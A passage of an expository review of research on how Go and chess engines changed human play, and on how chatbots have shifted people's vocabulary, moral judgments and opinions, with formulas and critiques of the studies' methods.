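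This objection weakens all five tests. An engine often rates more than ten opening moves almost equally, and experts know many of them, so a move that differs from the engine's first choice may still be a memorized engine move. An opponent who leaves the preferred line has usually switched to another familiar pattern. Adding engine games to the database doesn't help much, because players who took every corner pattern from an engine could still combine them in an order that appears in none of those games. The tests make it unlikely that players were reciting whole sequences or always copying the first choice, but players may still have replaced one set of memorized corner patterns with another.

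It is less certain that people haven't improved in the part of the game that matters, which the blogger also concludes because the gains stop at move 60. The 2021 study counts each player's moves separately, so its gains last until about the 100th stone. The 2023 study counts both players' moves and reports gains up to move 50, so the studies differ on where the improvement ends. Choosing a corner pattern that suits the rest of the board also takes some judgment, even when the player has memorized it. A better test would search for corner patterns instead of whole-board sequences, and check whether moves improved where no known pattern applied.

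### Who improved most

Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, used the Go engine Leela Zero to grade the first 30 moves of 24,973 professional games played by 1,241 players from 2015 through 2019. They compared moves before and after February 2017, when an update to Leela, an earlier engine by the same developer, gave the public its first engine stronger than the best professionals. Before the update, players' moves averaged 2.47 percentage points below Leela Zero's best choice. Afterward, the gap was 0.756 points smaller, a drop of about 30%.

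The improvement was gradual. The trend that Choi and colleagues fitted implies a gain of about 0.15 points in the first full quarter after the update and about 1.3 points by the end of 2019. This looks more like people learning than a sudden change in how the games were recorded or selected.

Players below the median age of about 27 gained 0.20 to 0.27 points more than older ones, although the two groups had moved in parallel before 2017. Weaker professionals improved slightly more than the strongest, by up to 49% in the lowest groups and up to 45% in the top tenth. Players from China and South Korea improved more than players from Japan, where people had searched for AlphaGo far less. How much the human reference in Go moved therefore depends on whose games it contains, and a collection full of young Chinese and Korean professionals would have moved the most.

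The gains were again concentrated in the opening. Younger players' extra improvement averaged 0.203 points per move over the first 30 moves and 0.050 over the first 180, so about two-thirds of the total came in the first 30. Choi and colleagues suggest that players have the most to learn in the opening because that is where they are least able to calculate.

Moves did not improve after the 2015 release of Crazy Stone, an engine far below professional level. Unlimited practice against an engine was apparently not enough for professionals, who needed one that was better than they were.

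### Better by whose standard?

All of these studies grade moves with an engine, so a player can earn a good grade by adopting the engine's mistakes. The Korean professionals could even study with Leela Zero, the engine that graded them. In a footnote to their 2021 study, Shin and colleagues acknowledge that their "optimal" decision is the best the engine can find, not necessarily the true best move. Their measure picked out a game in which a young professional later admitted to using an engine, which shows that it detects engine-like play but not that such play is good.

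Players' decisions show much the same improvement when graded with KataGo instead of Leela Zero. This supports the finding only a little, because both engines learned mainly by playing against themselves and may share some mistakes.

Game results are a better check because they don't depend on an engine's evaluations. In the 2020 version of the Korean study, Shin and colleagues found that winners' moves fell short of Leela Zero's by an average of 3.43 percentage points of winning chances, and losers' moves by 3.88. Over 75 moves a side, that difference adds up to about 34 percentage points, so Leela Zero's evaluations do track who wins. But every game has a winner and a loser, whatever the year, so this comparison can't show that the professionals of 2019 would beat those of 2014.

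A change in who wins would be stronger evidence. Choi and colleagues found that younger players won 53.1% of their games against older players in 2015 and 2016, and 58.5% from 2017 through 2019. Adjusting for rank and other factors reduced the increase to 2.4 percentage points, and better move quality explained about 19% of that. Age complicates this result as well, because a professional who was 17 in 2015 would probably have gained on a 45-year-old opponent by 2019 even without Go engines.

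The improvement was also modest when converted to the final score. The blogger tuesdaybornwhale reports that an engine estimates White's win rate on an empty board at 44% with a 6.5-point bonus and 60% with a 7.5-point bonus, so one point of territory is worth about 16 percentage points when the game is even. Choi and colleagues' average gain of 0.756 percentage points per move comes to about 11 percentage points over a player's 15 opening moves, or roughly two-thirds of a point of territory. That could decide a game between two engines, but it matters less between people because they make many larger mistakes later.

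The long flat stretch before 2016 is also hard to interpret. Professionals studied openings throughout those 66 years, yet KataGo's grades show little progress. Perhaps opening play didn't improve. Players may also have been getting better at choosing moves that human opponents found hard to answer, which wouldn't raise their grades because KataGo's evaluation doesn't depend on who the opponent is.

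Engines win with the moves they prefer, so those moves are probably better on average. Game results are much weaker evidence about any particular move. If both players learn the same mistake from an engine, neither will punish it and the results won't reveal it.

### When only half of Europe had chess computers

Chess is an earlier case where the improvement showed up in results. Commercial chess computers went on sale in Western Europe in 1977, but players in the Soviet Union could hardly get one until about 1989. *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) used this difference to estimate how much the computers helped players, with data on over 20,000 players and more than 500,000 tournament games from 1970 to 2000.

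While only Western players had access to chess computers, their ratings rose by about 11 points relative to Soviet players. This made a Western player about 3% more likely to beat a previously equal Soviet player. The two groups did not differ systematically before 1977, and the Western advantage disappeared after 1989.

Western Europe and the Soviet Union differed in many other ways, so Gaessler and Piezunka looked for evidence specific to the computers. Early machines always opened the same way when they had White, so people got better practice by taking White themselves. Western players improved more with White than with Black, which politics or prosperity wouldn't explain. Only players weaker than the machines on sale at the time benefited, and the gains were larger for those with few chess events nearby.

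When Gaessler and Piezunka graded moves with Stockfish, they found an improvement, but it was too imprecise to distinguish from chance. They also knew only whether players lived where computers were available, not whether they owned one. Their estimate of the effect therefore averages users with non-users, which probably makes it too small.

Researchers found that players with access to computers improved overall but became worse at taking advantage of opponents' blunders. The computers did not get tired or lose concentration, so people who trained with them saw fewer of the careless mistakes that human opponents make.

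### Why ratings can hide an improvement

Gaessler and Piezunka could see the gain in ratings only because many players didn't share it. A chess rating measures strength relative to other players. After each game, a player's rating *R* changes to

$$R'=R+K(S-E),\qquad E=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(R-R_{\text{opp}})/400}}$$

where *S* is the result (1 for a win, ½ for a draw, 0 for a loss), *E* is the expected score and *K* sets how quickly ratings move. The expected score depends only on the difference between the two ratings. A player rated 2000 should score about 0.76 per game against one rated 1800. If both improve by the equivalent of 100 points, the stronger one still scores about 0.76, and on average neither rating changes. Had every player in Europe bought a chess computer in 1977, all of them could have improved without any effect on average ratings.

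Draws offer a way around this problem. Strong players draw with each other more often than weak players do, so a rise in draws at the same ratings suggests people are playing like stronger players. Go games almost never end in a draw, which is one reason Go researchers have to grade the moves.

Ben-Moshe and Genesove (2026), in *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes*, applied this idea to 3.9 million in-person tournament games played between March 2015 and November 2023. They compared games from before the Covid pandemic with games from September 2021 onward, when regular play had resumed. The share of draws rose from about 24% to about 28%, even though the median rating fell from 1951 to 1928, which should have meant slightly fewer draws.

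Two players rated 2000 used to each win about 35% of their games against each other and draw 30%, averaged over both colors. Afterward, each won about 32.5% and they drew 35%. Both still averaged half a point per game, so the extra draws did not change either rating on average.

Ben-Moshe and Genesove then worked out which earlier rating would have produced the new results. Their best straight-line fit was

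$$f(R)=559.9+0.792\,R$$

which turns a rating of 2000 into an earlier 2144 and a rating of 1700 into 1906. They fitted the line only to draws, but it also accounted for more than 90% of the changes in wins for White and wins for Black. A rating of 2000 was higher than about 75% of players' ratings before the pandemic, while 2144 was higher than about 88% of them. Players did not climb past their rivals, however. Their rankings changed about as much across the pandemic as over similar periods before it, as one would expect if players at every level had improved.

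This matters for anyone who defines a human reference by rating. If a developer trained one model on games by players rated 2000 before 2020 and another on games by players rated 2000 afterward, the second model would copy people who get the results of a stronger group, even though their rating is the same.

The figure of 144 points still depends on why players draw more often. They might be making fewer mistakes, they might have memorized safe openings, or they might have become more cautious. Ben-Moshe and Genesove had the games' results but not the moves, so they could not distinguish between these explanations.

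### Were engines the cause?

The pandemic is less of a problem for the Go evidence than for the chess evidence because the change in Go came first. Choi and colleagues' data end in 2019, and the Korean data end in March 2020. Neither lockdowns nor the move to online tournaments can explain an improvement that was already clear by then. The 2023 study runs to 2021 and includes some pandemic games, but the rise it reports also began before the pandemic.

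In chess, Stockfish 12 came out in the middle of the interruption, but it isn't obvious why one more strong engine should matter. Ben-Moshe and Genesove suggest that players used to doubt engines in some slow, strategic positions, and that Stockfish 12 removed almost all of that doubt, so players could accept the recommended move and spend their time working out why it was good. This change would matter to anyone who relies on players to question engines, but the data contain no direct evidence that it happened.

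The study considered several other explanations for the increase in draws. If players had returned from the pandemic rusty or cautious, the increase should have faded, but draws remained common through late 2023. The study found no rule change that would explain the timing. The mix of players changed, but when the same two people met before and after the pandemic with the same colors, draws still rose by about four percentage points.

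Part of the increase may continue an earlier trend. Before the pandemic, the draw rate at given ratings was rising by about 0.2 percentage points a year. The midpoints of the two periods are about five years apart, so this trend could account for one of the four points. Among pairs who met again with the same colors, the draw rate was rising by about 0.4 points a year, enough to explain roughly half the increase. The rest looks like a jump, since the draw rate in 36 of the 38 months from October 2020 onward exceeded the highest monthly rate before the pandemic.

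Ratings may also have been deflating for reasons unrelated to engines, meaning that a given rating came to represent stronger play than before. In March 2024 the international chess federation, FIDE, raised ratings below 2000 because it was concerned about deflation. It added 120 points at 1700 and nothing at 2000 or above. Like the gains Ben-Moshe and Genesove estimated, this adjustment was larger for weaker players, but it doesn't explain the 144 points they found at 2000.

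The hardest alternative to rule out is that the pandemic itself changed how people prepare. Players spent more than a year competing mostly online, and they may have picked up new openings or habits there that they kept when they returned to the board. Better engines could have contributed to that change, since the main chess websites adopted the new Stockfish within a few months. Ben-Moshe and Genesove say they can't separate the engine's effect from the pandemic's. That would require records of how individual players prepared, or a group of players who spent the same months playing online without the new engine.

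## Did human play move toward the engines' play?

Human play moved toward the engines' play in some respects. After 2017, professional Go players took up corner sequences that they had almost never played before and that engines rate highly. Professionals in shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, began choosing engines' moves more often. In other respects, human play stayed where it was or moved slightly away from the engines'. Much of the research people cite on this question measures only whether play changed or became more uniform, and both can happen without people playing more like engines.

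### Change, concentration and convergence

Change means people choose differently than before. Concentration means a few options make up a larger share of people's choices. Convergence means the distribution of human choices gets closer to the AI's.

Suppose Go had only four openings, A to D, and an engine always played D. The table shows how people's play could shift from the same starting point.

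| | A | B | C | D | Concentration index | Engine's divergence from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | 30% | 10% | 10% | 0.36 | 3.3 bits |
| Change alone | 30% | 50% | 10% | 10% | 0.36 | 3.3 bits |
| Concentration without convergence | 90% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0.82 | 3.3 bits |
| Convergence without concentration | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.25 | 2.0 bits |

The concentration index is the sum of the squared shares, and it reaches 1 when everyone plays the same opening. The last column is the KL divergence from the engine's policy to the human one. In the bottom row, people moved toward the engine while their play became more varied, because they added its opening to the ones they already used. Game records are enough to measure change and concentration, but measuring convergence also requires knowing what the engine would play.

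Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Collective creativity in hybrid societies*, trace much of the disagreement about AI and creativity to people confusing novelty with diversity. Novelty is how far a single work departs from earlier ones, and diversity is how much the works in a population differ from each other. AI can raise novelty while lowering diversity. Something like this seems to have happened in Go, where individual games departed from previously recorded move sequences earlier, while the corner patterns players favored became less varied.

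### The corner patterns that took over

The team that measured professionals' gains in move quality also studied *joseki*, the standard corner exchanges that players memorize (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025, *The dual edges of AI*). They used nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 through 2021 and defined a pattern as the first eight alternating moves in one quarter of the board. They included only the first corner where a fight began, because stones already on the board affect play in later corners.

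Before the engine Leela came out in February 2017, the four most common patterns made up 8% to 13% of the total each year. Soon afterward their share reached 37%. The concentration index rose from about 0.005, the value 200 equally common patterns would produce, to about 0.05, the value for 20 such patterns.

A single pattern accounts for much of this increase. Professionals almost never played it before 2017, but at its peak it made up 18.7% of all patterns. If that peak fell in the same year as the index's peak of 0.05, the square of the pattern's share (0.035) made up about 70% of the index, and the tenfold rise mostly reflects one very popular sequence. Players could still have used many rarer patterns alongside it.

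The five most common patterns from before 2017 also soon fell out of use, and four of the five that replaced them had been rare. This is a real version of the earlier move 37 example. An engine that always played the new top pattern would have diverged very widely from people before 2017, but by only about 2.4 bits at the pattern's peak.

The strongest players' openings became the most uniform. By 2021 the ten most common patterns made up 66.8% of openings started by players in the top tenth of the rankings and 52.6% of those started by the bottom tenth, up from 4.0% and 2.5% in 2003. Choi and colleagues suggest that an engine shows which move is better without explaining why, so a player needs great skill to use the advice and handle the positions that follow. The best players may also avoid inferior openings because their opponents are more likely to punish them. Either way, a developer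 who builds a human reference from elite games to capture the best human judgment would be using the play that changed most.

After 2017, players also spent less time on the corner patterns and more time later in the game, in positions they could not have prepared. They probably worked out the patterns at home with an engine and then played them from memory.

Choi and colleagues describe this as rapid convergence on patterns that AI rated optimal. Their evidence that AI rated them optimal is indirect. A good corner pattern leaves both players with fair chances, and the estimated probability of winning changes less from move to move in the new patterns than in the old ones. This shows that engines rate the new patterns well, but not how often engines play them. Engines rate many opening moves almost equally, so players could have settled on one good pattern out of many by copying each other.

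Still, it seems unlikely that professionals discovered so many new favorites on their own just after the first strong public engine appeared. The engine's influence also remains when people copy its moves from each other. Youngblood and colleagues describe an experiment in which the first generation of learners included three AI agents that used a counterintuitive strategy. Only about one person in 600 found the strategy alone, yet it spread and persisted through four later generations made up entirely of people.

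### Four centuries of opening moves

The change looks less dramatic over a much longer record. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) analyzes 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024, focusing mostly on Black's first move and White's reply. There are 16,902 possible pairs of these moves if rotations and mirror images of the board count as the same, but only 256 appear in the database, and the eight most common account for 90% of the games.

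Beheim measured diversity as the effective number of openings,

$$D=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big)$$

where *pᵢ* is the share of games that begin with opening *i*. If people used ten openings equally often, *D* would be 10. If they also used a hundred others once in a while, it would rise only a little. For the whole database *D* is 11.1.

By this measure, diversity fell before the superhuman engines arrived. It declined after the early 1980s, reached a low in 1996 and hit its lowest point in 2012, four years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. It then rose moderately around the time the engines arrived.

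Beheim measured how much openings changed from one year to the next using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average KL divergence of two distributions from the midpoint between them. It is zero when the distributions are identical and stays finite even when an opening appears in only one of the two years. The divergence spiked in 2018 and then fell back to the levels seen before AlphaGo. The third, fourth and fifth moves showed the same pattern. Beheim calls the disruption modest and short-lived compared with the early 1930s, when young professionals introduced a wave of experimental openings, or the years after the Second World War, when nearly all of those experiments disappeared.

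The fall after 2018 means only that openings changed less from one year to the next, not that players went back to their old ones. Suppose players had chosen opening X in 90% of games and Y in 10% every year through 2017, then reversed the proportions in 2018 and kept them there. The divergence between consecutive years would be zero through 2017, jump to about 0.53 bits in 2018 and return to zero in 2019. A chart of yearly change would look as if the disturbance had passed, even though the reversal was permanent. Comparing the openings of 2024 with those of 2015 would show whether players returned to their old ones.

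Beheim also found evidence that the break with the past was limited. When he mapped games by how similar their first 50 moves were, no new clusters appeared after AlphaGo, and the main families of openings were still those established during the 20th century. Players could have changed how often they used each family, or how they played within it, without creating a new one.

So both studies could be right. Beheim's main measures mostly record which points the players take first, while Choi and colleagues follow eight moves of close fighting in a corner. Two games can begin on the same two points and then have different corner exchanges. Beheim's diagrams of the first seven moves fit this explanation. In one popular family of openings, each player begins by taking the 4-4 point (four lines in from both edges) in neighboring corners. Players tried many more continuations of it after 1992,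 when they began to meet online, but some of that variety disappeared once superhuman engines arrived.

Beheim links the earlier loss of diversity to how players were organized. Openings were most varied when there were about half as many players as today, divided into many small communities. Travel and the internet then merged these communities into a few large ones, where a good idea reaches everyone quickly and the alternatives die out. Youngblood and colleagues conclude that anyone who blames AI for uniform play has to separate AI's effect from the effect of the networks through which it reached people.

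For corner patterns, the timing partly separates the engines' influence from the effect of players connecting online. The share of the top four patterns stayed low and stable from 2003 through 2016, while the internet was already connecting players around the world, and then roughly tripled. Better connections alone don't explain the sudden jump, although they may explain why the new patterns spread so fast. For the first two moves, online connections are the better explanation, because most of the decline happened before any superhuman engine existed to copy.

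### Does engine feedback narrow chess openings?

The chess site Lichess provides a more direct test of whether engines make people's choices more uniform. After a game, a player can ask Stockfish to grade every move and show what would have been better. *Who Benefits from AI?* (Riedl and Bogert, 2024) studied about 403,000 games that 52,251 people played against bots. The study used these games because Lichess shows whether someone requested an analysis but not who did, and in a game against a bot, the request almost certainly came from the human player.

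People who had requested more analyses used a narrower range of openings as a group (the correlation was −0.59). This could be because serious players both study more and specialize more. To test whether the AI feedback itself had an effect, Riedl and Bogert looked at 42 major updates to the site between late 2020 and mid-2023. They classified 24 as related to the feedback because the release notes mentioned "analysis", and used the other 18 for comparison. Most players wouldn't have known when an update was coming, so a sudden shift in openings just afterward is unlikely to be due to a change in which players were motivated.

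The diversity of openings was 0.14 standard deviations lower (standard error 0.07) in the 15 days after an analysis-related update than in the 15 days before. After the other updates, it was 0.19 standard deviations higher. It was nearly the same before and after 100 dates with no update. Over 30 days before and after instead of 15, the drop following analysis-related updates grew to 0.27 standard deviations.

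These results suggest that engine feedback narrows people's openings, but the evidence isn't strong. The 42 updates came about 22 days apart on average, so the period after one update often overlapped the period before the next, especially with the longer windows. A release note that mentions analysis also doesn't show that people used the engine more afterward. And a drop of 0.14 standard deviations is small beside the change in Go, where the share of the top four patterns tripled.

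Riedl and Bogert also found that players who had received more feedback were somewhat more likely to repeat an opening from one of their last five games, especially if they were stronger players. This suggests specialization, but not necessarily in the openings Stockfish rates highest. A player who learns about mistakes from an engine has a reason to stay with a familiar opening and play it better, even if the engine would have chosen a different one. The study is evidence of concentration, but it leaves open whether players also converged on the engine's play.

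### When the engine moves toward people

People and engines can also play alike because the engines developed human-like play independently, which Beheim calls "convergence." The 2016 version of AlphaGo learned partly from human games, but its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself. Nobody knew beforehand whether such a program would rediscover human openings or show that people had been playing badly all along. Beheim concludes that engines largely rediscovered the human openings. He cites a similar result in chess, where AlphaZero learned by self-play and came to play many of the same first moves as humans, in roughly the same proportions.

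Agreement of this kind doesn't threaten source independence. If people reached an opening over centuries of play and a program reached it without seeing any of their games, each result is some evidence that the other was right. If players agree with the program because they studied it, their agreement adds much less evidence. The two kinds of agreement look the same in a recent set of games, so a score based on how often people and the engine choose the same move would not distinguish them.

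Old game records can distinguish copying from other causes of agreement between players and engines. Players in 1990 can't have copied a modern engine, so if their moves match its moves, either the engine learned from human games or both found the same good moves. Agreement that appears only in games after 2016 may come from copying. A researcher could therefore measure how far the engine's play is from the older games, and count only a later reduction in that distance as possible drift toward the engine.

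Beheim's evidence for Go is less direct. He removed every game that involved a superhuman program, so he did not compare the engines' openings with people's. Players kept the old families of openings after they began consulting engines, and he inferred from this that the engines' openings agree with people's. The inference is reasonable, because professionals would probably have abandoned openings that every engine rated as bad. But players may also have kept openings that engines rated as only acceptable, out of habit or because they knew how to play on from them.

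### A rise in tension that began too early

*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) compared people with engines over most of the game, not just the opening. It measured "strategic tension", which is high when many unsettled parts of the board depend on each other, so that one move can change the fate of several groups of stones.

For each position, they had KataGo predict who would end up owning each point. They then treated the board as a network that links groups of connected stones to each other and to contested empty areas. To find the links, they added a stone at a random empty point, recorded how the predictions shifted, and repeated this several times. The strength of the link between parts *i* and *j* is

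$$w_{ij}=e^{-d_{ij}/L}\;\Big|\overline{\Delta_i\Delta_j}\Big|\;\frac{\sqrt{E_iE_j}}{19}$$

Here *dᵢⱼ* is the distance between the two parts, and *L* is a length that shrinks as the board fills. Δ is the shift in a part's predicted ownership, and the bar means an average over the random stones. *E* depends on how many free points a group touches or how large a contested area is. A link is strong when the two parts are close and their predictions tend to shift at the same time.

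Tension is the largest eigenvalue of the table of all these strengths, and it measures how strongly the whole network is connected. It is *w* if only two parts are linked, with strength *w*, and 4*w* if five parts are all linked to each other with that strength. A board with several separate fights therefore has much lower tension than one where the same fights all affect each other.

Tension in professional games stayed fairly steady from 1980 to 2007, began to rise around 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and then settled at a level still higher than before. After 2016, professionals came close to Leela Zero, which scored only slightly above them in the middle of the game. By this measure, professional play moved toward the engine's.

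Cerioli and colleagues attribute the rise to learning from AI, and its beginning to early programs such as Crazy Stone. The link to early programs is hard to believe, because they were far weaker than professionals, and professionals' moves did not improve even after a later version of Crazy Stone came out in 2015. Something else probably started the rise and may have kept contributing to it after 2016. AlphaGo and its successors could account for the faster rise that followed, but not for the whole difference between the professionals of the 1990s and those of today.

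General improvement does not obviously explain the change in professionals' tension. Among players of different ranks in 2018 and 2019, tension was highest for beginners, who get into crowded local fights, and was steadily lower at higher ranks. If professionals had only improved in the ordinary way, one might expect their tension to fall. This assumes that progress at the very top follows the same path as progress from beginner to expert, which may not be true.

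Simpler features of play did not all change the way tension did. Cerioli and colleagues also compared professionals with programs of mixed strength that played in computer tournaments. The next table shows whether professionals moved toward or away from those programs' play after 2016.

| Feature of play | Tournament programs, compared with professionals before 2016 | Professionals after 2016 | Direction |
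|---|---|---|---|
| Tension | Higher | Higher | Toward |
| Captured stones | More | More | Toward |
| Free points next to each group | Fewer | Fewer | Toward |
| Size of connected groups | Similar | Larger | Away |
| Distance from the previous move | Farther | Slightly closer | Away |
| Distance from the edge | Closer to the edge | Slightly farther from it | Away |
| Contact with enemy stones | Less often | More often | Away |

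Human play moved toward the engines' play in captures but away from it in the distance between moves, so the result depends on the measure. It also depends on which engine is used for comparison. The tournament programs are a poor stand-in for the engines that professionals study, because they ranged from amateur to superhuman strength and their games ended with an average margin of about 109 points, compared with 19 for professionals. Leela Zero, which professionals did study, was already close to human players in where it placed its stones, so human play had little room to move closer.

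Players seem to have taken on the engines' style without acquiring their ability to handle the tense positions that result. In games that were still close, professionals after 2016 made a mistake worth more than three points on 4.4% of their moves, about twice the rate of the tournament programs. Their mistakes were rare in the first 40 moves and became much more common in the middle of the game, where tension peaks. The mistakes were identified with KataGo, which may favor other programs built in a similar way.

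### How often players choose the engine's move

The most direct measure of convergence is how often a player chooses the same move as an engine. The website Live in the Future, citing the Korean Baduk (Go) League, reports a rate of 37.5% for Shin Jin-seo and an average of 28.5% for professionals. Shin matches the AI about a third more often than the average professional, but he still chooses a different move more than 60% of the time.

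The average is lower than the 40% agreement that Shin and colleagues found in games played mostly before AlphaGo. Professionals' moves have come much closer to engines' standards since 2017, so the two figures almost certainly measure different things.

The 40% covers only the opening. A rate for whole games would also include the middle and end, where players have no memorized sequences to help them. The match rate also depends on the engine and how long it runs, since changing either sometimes changes which move is ranked first. It depends on how near-ties are counted, too. If an engine rates four moves as equally good and a player picks one of them at random, the player loses no advantage but matches the engine's first choice only 25% of the time. Counting any of the four as a match would raise that to 100%.

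*The Influence of Shogi AI on Professional Player's Records* used a shogi engine to examine professional games and found that players agreed with the engine significantly more often from around 2017, when strong engines were becoming widespread. The study compared games over time, which is necessary to show drift, and unlike the studies of opening diversity, it measured closeness to an engine directly.

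Even a rising match rate doesn't prove that players were copying engines. In many positions one move is clearly best, and both players and engines find it more often as they improve, so their moves will match more often whether or not the players use engines. This kind of agreement is fairly harmless when human play serves as a reference, because the players are still using their own judgment.

Positions where the engine rates several moves as equally good would help to separate copying from improvement. Better judgment gives a player no reason to prefer the engine's first choice among those moves, so if professionals increasingly pick it anyway, they are probably copying the engine as well as improving. The test could compare games from before and after 2017, using an engine that professionals actually studied. It should leave out the corner patterns that everyone now knows, since a few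 popular sequences could otherwise produce most of the effect.

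## Is human language drifting toward AI text in the same way?

People have picked up some of the words that chatbots favor, even in unscripted speech. This change is much smaller than the one in Go openings, and part of it has already reversed. Writing has changed far more, mainly because people now submit text that a language model wrote or edited.

The change in speech counts as drift because people talk differently even when no AI is at hand. The change in writing is mostly contamination, meaning AI output recorded as a person's work. Contamination happens more easily in writing than in Go, where it requires cheating that organizers try to prevent. Writers can just copy and paste AI text, and often nobody objects.

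### Chatbot words in unscripted speech

To measure drift in language, researchers need words that people produced without a model's help. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* that words such as "significant" were becoming more common in machine-learning talks, but conference talks are doubtful evidence because speakers may have read from a script that a chatbot polished.

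In *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) studied conversational podcasts about science and technology. They collected 1,326 episodes of 17 shows, half from before 2022 and half from after, totaling about 22 million words. They looked for 34 words that earlier research had linked to language models, and 20 appeared in the episodes. As a baseline they used synonyms, such as "explore" and "investigate" for "delve", and 87 of these appeared.

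Words that chatbots overuse became about 23% more common on average, with more weight given to the words that could be measured reliably. Their synonyms rose by about 3%, which could be due to chance. Changes in the overused words varied widely. "Surpass" and "boast" more than doubled in frequency, while "realm" and "crucial", also in this group, became significantly rarer. "Delve" rose 47%, but only from about 30 uses to about 50, too few to rule out chance.

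Some of the increase may have causes other than chatbots' style. Anderson and colleagues suspect that "align" rose partly because people were discussing how to align AI with human values. They also balanced the two periods by number of episodes rather than number of words. Lex Fridman's show, which has very long interviews, supplied about 21% of the words in the earlier period and 31% in the later one, so its guests' vocabulary counts for more after 2022.

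Anderson and colleagues leave open whether AI caused the change. Many of these words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Models may have picked up and amplified an existing trend, or the trend may have continued without their influence. Deciding between these explanations requires estimating how people would have talked without ChatGPT.

Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, produced such an estimate, and have since extended their data to April 2026. They had GPT models edit thousands of older texts and noted which words the models added most. For each word, they then built a "synthetic control", a weighted mix of words that the models neither favored nor avoided. The estimated effect of ChatGPT in month *t* is

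$$\text{effect}_t=y_t-\sum_j w_j\,x_{j,t}$$

where *y* is the share of podcast episodes that contain the word, *xⱼ* is the same share for comparison word *j*, and the weights *wⱼ* add up to 1. They chose the weights so that the mix followed the word as closely as possible before ChatGPT's release. If a word was already rising steadily, its control should be rising too.

They applied this to 824,634 episodes that their software classified as spontaneous conversation. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" was about 44% above its control 13 to 18 months after the release (error range 22% to 63%). This is close to the increase that Anderson and colleagues found but couldn't distinguish from chance. Of the 36 words that the GPT models favored most, the use of 28 sped up after the release and the use of 8 slowed down. "Delve" did not rise in sports podcasts.

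Yakura and colleagues repeated the analysis with false release dates to test whether use of the favored words would have accelerated without ChatGPT. They found no acceleration for 28 dates early enough that the following 18 months ended before ChatGPT existed, so the later rise is unlikely to be just the continuation of an old trend. ChatGPT may have amplified a fashion that people started, but it would still have changed how people talk, which is what matters when human language is used as a reference.

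Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random. After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 had noticed anything odd about its vocabulary. The experiment covers only minutes, but because the chatbot's words were chosen at random, they can't have reflected habits the participants already had.

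The rise of "delve" didn't last. By early 2026 it had fallen about 15% below its control in science and technology podcasts, and 35% below in a sample of podcasts on all kinds of subjects. Newer GPT models use the word less, and many people now recognize it as a sign of AI writing. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" have stayed common. Unlike Go players, who have no reason to give up a good opening because engines play it, speakers may well give up a word that makes them sound like a chatbot.

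These shifts are also tiny when measured as a KL divergence. In Anderson and colleagues' data, "delve" went from 2.93 to 4.30 uses per million words. If nothing else changed, the new word distribution would diverge from the old one by about 0.0000004 bits per word, or 0.04 bits over a book of 100,000 words. By contrast, when professionals took up a corner pattern they had almost never played, a single choice could shift by many bits. A few dozen fashionable words will hardly affect an anchor, so it matters more whether people also pick up a model's opinions and judgments.

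### Opinions and moral judgments

People can adopt a chatbot's way of making moral judgments and keep it for at least two weeks. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two chatbots on GPT-4o. One argued from moral rules, such as never killing an innocent person, and the other argued for whatever produced the best overall outcome. In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed the same dilemmas with one of the chatbots, and two weeks after that they judged them alone again.

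In half of the dilemmas, doing harm leads to a better overall outcome. In the other half it does not, so both ways of thinking reject it. Comparing the two halves gives separate scores for outcome-based thinking (*U*) and rule-based thinking (*D*):

$$U=P(\text{reject}\mid\text{harm doesn't pay})-P(\text{reject}\mid\text{harm pays}),\qquad D=\frac{P(\text{reject}\mid\text{harm pays})}{1-U}$$

Someone who rejects harm 90% of the time when it brings no benefit and 50% of the time when it does has a *U* of 0.4 and a *D* of about 0.83.

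Each chatbot raised the score for the kind of thinking it argued for and barely changed the other score. Two weeks later, the two groups still differed by 0.53 standard deviations in rule-based thinking and 0.73 in outcome-based thinking. Participants answered the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered their conclusions instead of reasoning differently.

A second experiment, with 274 Americans, added a control group and asked about 11 public policies that the chatbots had not discussed, such as legal euthanasia and mandatory vaccination. Lyu and colleagues estimate that the rule-based chatbot made people less willing to vote for each of the 11 by strengthening their rule-based thinking. The outcome-based chatbot had no detectable effect of this kind. The estimate is weaker evidence than the rest of the study because the experiment randomized which chatbot people talked to,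 but not how their moral thinking related to their politics.

Less direct forms of influence can also shift people's views. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, 2,582 people wrote about public questions with an autocomplete tool that favored one side, and their answers in a later survey moved toward that side. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, which covered the study's publication in March 2026, lists the death penalty and voting rights for felons among the topics. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) reports an experiment with 2,004 people. Those whose mock search results included an AI summary ended up closer to its position than those who saw no summary.

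In all of these experiments, the researchers deliberately gave the AI a slant. The results show that models can change what people think, but not that everyday chatbots have moved a whole population's morals or politics in one direction. *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024) tested ordinary ChatGPT and found that it made people's ideas more alike, with a small lasting effect. On the third day, while people were using it to generate ideas, their ideas had a similarity score of 0.48, compared with 0.32 for people working without it. On day 30, long after they had stopped using it, the scores were 0.39 and 0.33.

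Learning from AI can also help people, as it seems to have helped Go players. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students with access to AI submitted essays with much more AI text, though the essays' length, readability and range of vocabulary barely changed. When they wrote without AI a week later, these students recalled more facts about the topic and argued more clearly than students who had not had access.

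### AI text in papers and peer reviews

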